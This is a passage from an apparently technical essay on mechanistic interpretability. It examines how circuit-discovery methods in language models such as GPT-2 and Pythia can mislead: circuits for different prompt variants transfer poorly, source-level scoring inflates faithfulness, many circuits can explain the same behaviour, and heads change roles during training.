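The usual search then found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 per cent of their edges and transferred almost perfectly across sets of prompts. Circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent expected from their sizes alone, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when one runs mainly through attention and the other through feed-forward blocks. This is an easy case, and two mechanisms in a pretrained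 language model might share far more of their parts.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found differences that are harder to dismiss. They wrote several versions of four familiar tasks, including IOI, varying the grammar, complexity or subject matter, and tested 136 pairs of versions in three models. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In GPT-2 small, they transferred in one direction for six of the seven pairs of IOI versions and in neither direction for the other.

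The best evidence of two mechanisms is that transfer fails in both directions. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other, the two may partly overlap, or one circuit may be larger, as in Pythia. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, which makes the last explanation less likely in their case.

They also showed that a circuit with a high score can contain two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

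| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit because it combined edges from both. Of its edges, 28 per cent appeared in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit. A researcher who tested only the mixed circuit would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore recommend grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before searching for a circuit, and treating the groups as hypotheses to test.

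### Scoring edges or whole components

The result of a transfer test depends on how the researcher scores the circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components, and the search selects two of those 40 edges. Edge-level scoring keeps the two and ablates the other 38, while source-level scoring keeps all 40 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

Source-level scoring therefore gives the circuit credit for connections it doesn't contain. For the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, it raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, from 12 to about 97 per cent. In Pythia-70M, which has far fewer connections to restore, the increase was 22 points. This can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect, so the researcher never finds out that it needed more edges or that different searches supply different ones.

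The 85 points are an extreme case, because the strict core leaves out most of what the model needs. A circuit that already scores 88 per cent can't gain that much. Source-level scoring is also a fair test of a claim that names only heads. It becomes misleading when the claim is about which head's output reaches which other head, as in the IOI account, because the score may come from the unselected connections.

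### Effects that the frequency study could miss

Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models, but these disappeared under zero ablation, so the researchers attribute them to resampling. This argument is weaker for the three largest models, because zero ablation reduced their accuracy almost to nothing and left little room for an advantage to appear.

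Their search also makes one decision about each edge for the whole prompt. If the model used the same edge at one token for rare words and at another for common words, the two circuits would look the same and would transfer perfectly. The search also can't detect when two bands use different features inside the same head. A finer grain could therefore reveal specialisation that this search misses.

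They did find one difference when they took layers as the time grain. They converted the activations after each layer into word probabilities, to see when the model settled on its final answer. This happened 61 to 72 per cent of the way through the layers for common words, and 78 to 90 per cent for rare words. Their results are consistent with the model using the same circuit to copy rare and common words, but not with it copying them in the same way at every layer.

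### When several explanations pass every test

Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't know the full set of circuits that would have worked. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list every working circuit. Their first example is a network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every subgraph and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. Some of these may differ only by a neuron or a connection that does nothing, since they didn't limit the search to the smallest circuits.

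The interpretations are a bigger problem than the circuits. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when inputs A and B are both off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes "A or B" if the researcher puts the cut-off between 0 and 1, and "A and B" if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. Both interpretations fit its activity. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

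They then started instead from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Exclusive-or can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these two algorithms have different intermediate steps. To test each one, the researchers changed the neurons that were supposed to hold the result of a step and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements of their steps in the network's neurons.

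Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. By this definition, the explanations of Méloux and colleagues' networks are not identifiable. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The problem was less severe when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four. A language model does far more than four things, so it might allow fewer readings, but nobody can list its circuits to check.

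Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found competing subgraphs in GPT-2 on the IOI task. They searched for one subgraph, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the edges found in either. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt when every edge outside it was set to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that the model normally supports the task in several ways at once, which goes beyond backup heads, since those take over only after an ablation.

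Their results don't quite establish that. A search over thousands of edges can find a subgraph that works when the rest of the network is switched off, even if the intact model never uses it. In their experiment, removing the first subgraph lowered accuracy to 46.2 per cent, about the same as guessing, although 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the network can't interfere with it.

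Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. One is to accept several explanations, as long as each serves its purpose. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model may not care which of two equally reliable accounts is right. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and predict the same results.

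The other reply is to demand stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit is of limited help, because several circuits can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network, with a justification for each part left out. They also suggest judging explanations by several independent tests. They leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would rule out all but one explanation.

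The better reply depends on where the explanations differ. The Pythia circuits have different edges but share most of the heads that do the copying, so a researcher can report those heads and leave the exact edges open. The two exclusive-or algorithms differ on what the network computes at each step. A coarser description would only hide that difference, so stricter tests are needed. Even if current tests can't identify a single explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi could still be right that a network contains a unique explanation of how it generalises.

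### Parts that change during training

So far the weights have stayed fixed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to a circuit during training. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that Pythia's developers saved as they trained the models on 300 billion tokens.

Individual heads changed their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model remained good at IOI.

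To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues scored each of its steps separately. For the step in which S-inhibition heads influence the name movers, for example, the score was

importance of the step = effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers ÷ effect of ablating everything that influences the name movers

These scores stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write to the output. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm persists while its components change. But they reselected the heads at each checkpoint based on what the heads did, so the result shows that the same kinds of heads kept mattering. A score of 50 per cent also means that half of the effect comes from parts that the algorithm doesn't include, and those parts could have changed.

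Later work has found more turnover. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) searched for induction heads separately at each checkpoint of three models with about a billion parameters. All three could continue repeated patterns early in training, but the heads that did this kept changing afterwards. Most of the heads in the final circuit had appeared within about the first 1 per cent of training. A researcher who traced only the final heads backwards would conclude that the circuit formed early and did not change, and would miss the heads that had continued patterns earlier and then stopped.

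A head that helps the model early in training can also harm its performance later. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracked three heads in layer 7. Two contributed early on, but by step 32,000 the model did better without either. The number of components needed to recover 80 per cent of the behaviour fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end of training.

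Training a finished model further can also change its circuits. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that many edges in circuits for recalling facts were replaced during the first pass through the new data, even though that data resembled the original training text. Some of this change may be noise, because two searches of the same unchanged Pythia-1.4B shared only 38.5 per cent of their edges. A study that compares checkpoints should therefore also repeat the search at a single checkpoint. A change in what a head does, such as head 4.6 no longer copying names, is better evidence than a change in a list of edges.

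Choosing a checkpoint means choosing a time window on a longer scale than the forward pass. To explain a deployed model, a researcher should study the deployed weights, and the resulting list of heads applies only to those weights. If the developer later updates the model, the algorithm may well stay the same, but someone has to test that. Explaining how the mechanism formed requires a series of checkpoints and a new search at each one.

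### A boundary statement

A report of a mechanism should state these choices where readers can find them. Seth and colleagues' software already saves the task, model, discovery method, size of the parts and settings with each circuit. The report should also include the temporal window and the changes the researchers tried. For changes of prompt, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores, transfer tests and at least three searches per condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more.

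For the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022, the statement could look like this:

| Item | IOI circuit | What published work leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A higher logit for the name that occurs once than for the name that occurs twice | Which parts make the model output a name at all |
| Bearer | GPT-2 small's network, without a sampler | Whether the same circuit would form from a different random start |
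| Prompts | Unfinished sentences from 15 templates, with 100 first names | Whether the two name orders need separate circuits |
| Baseline | Averages over prompts with three unrelated names | How much of the account holds for other contrasts, since the score depends on the ablation |
| Window | One forward pass, from the first token of the prompt to the last, with the final weights | When each head took on its role during training |
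| Grain | Whole attention heads at particular token positions | Which signals inside each head carry the information |
| Parts found | 26 of 144 heads | Whether the feed-forward blocks are components or background conditions |
| Changes tried | Other ablations, edges instead of heads, sentences in which both names repeat, and searches for alternative subgraphs | Whether the intact model uses the subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found, and why circuits for different versions of the task transfer so poorly in Rai and colleagues' tests |
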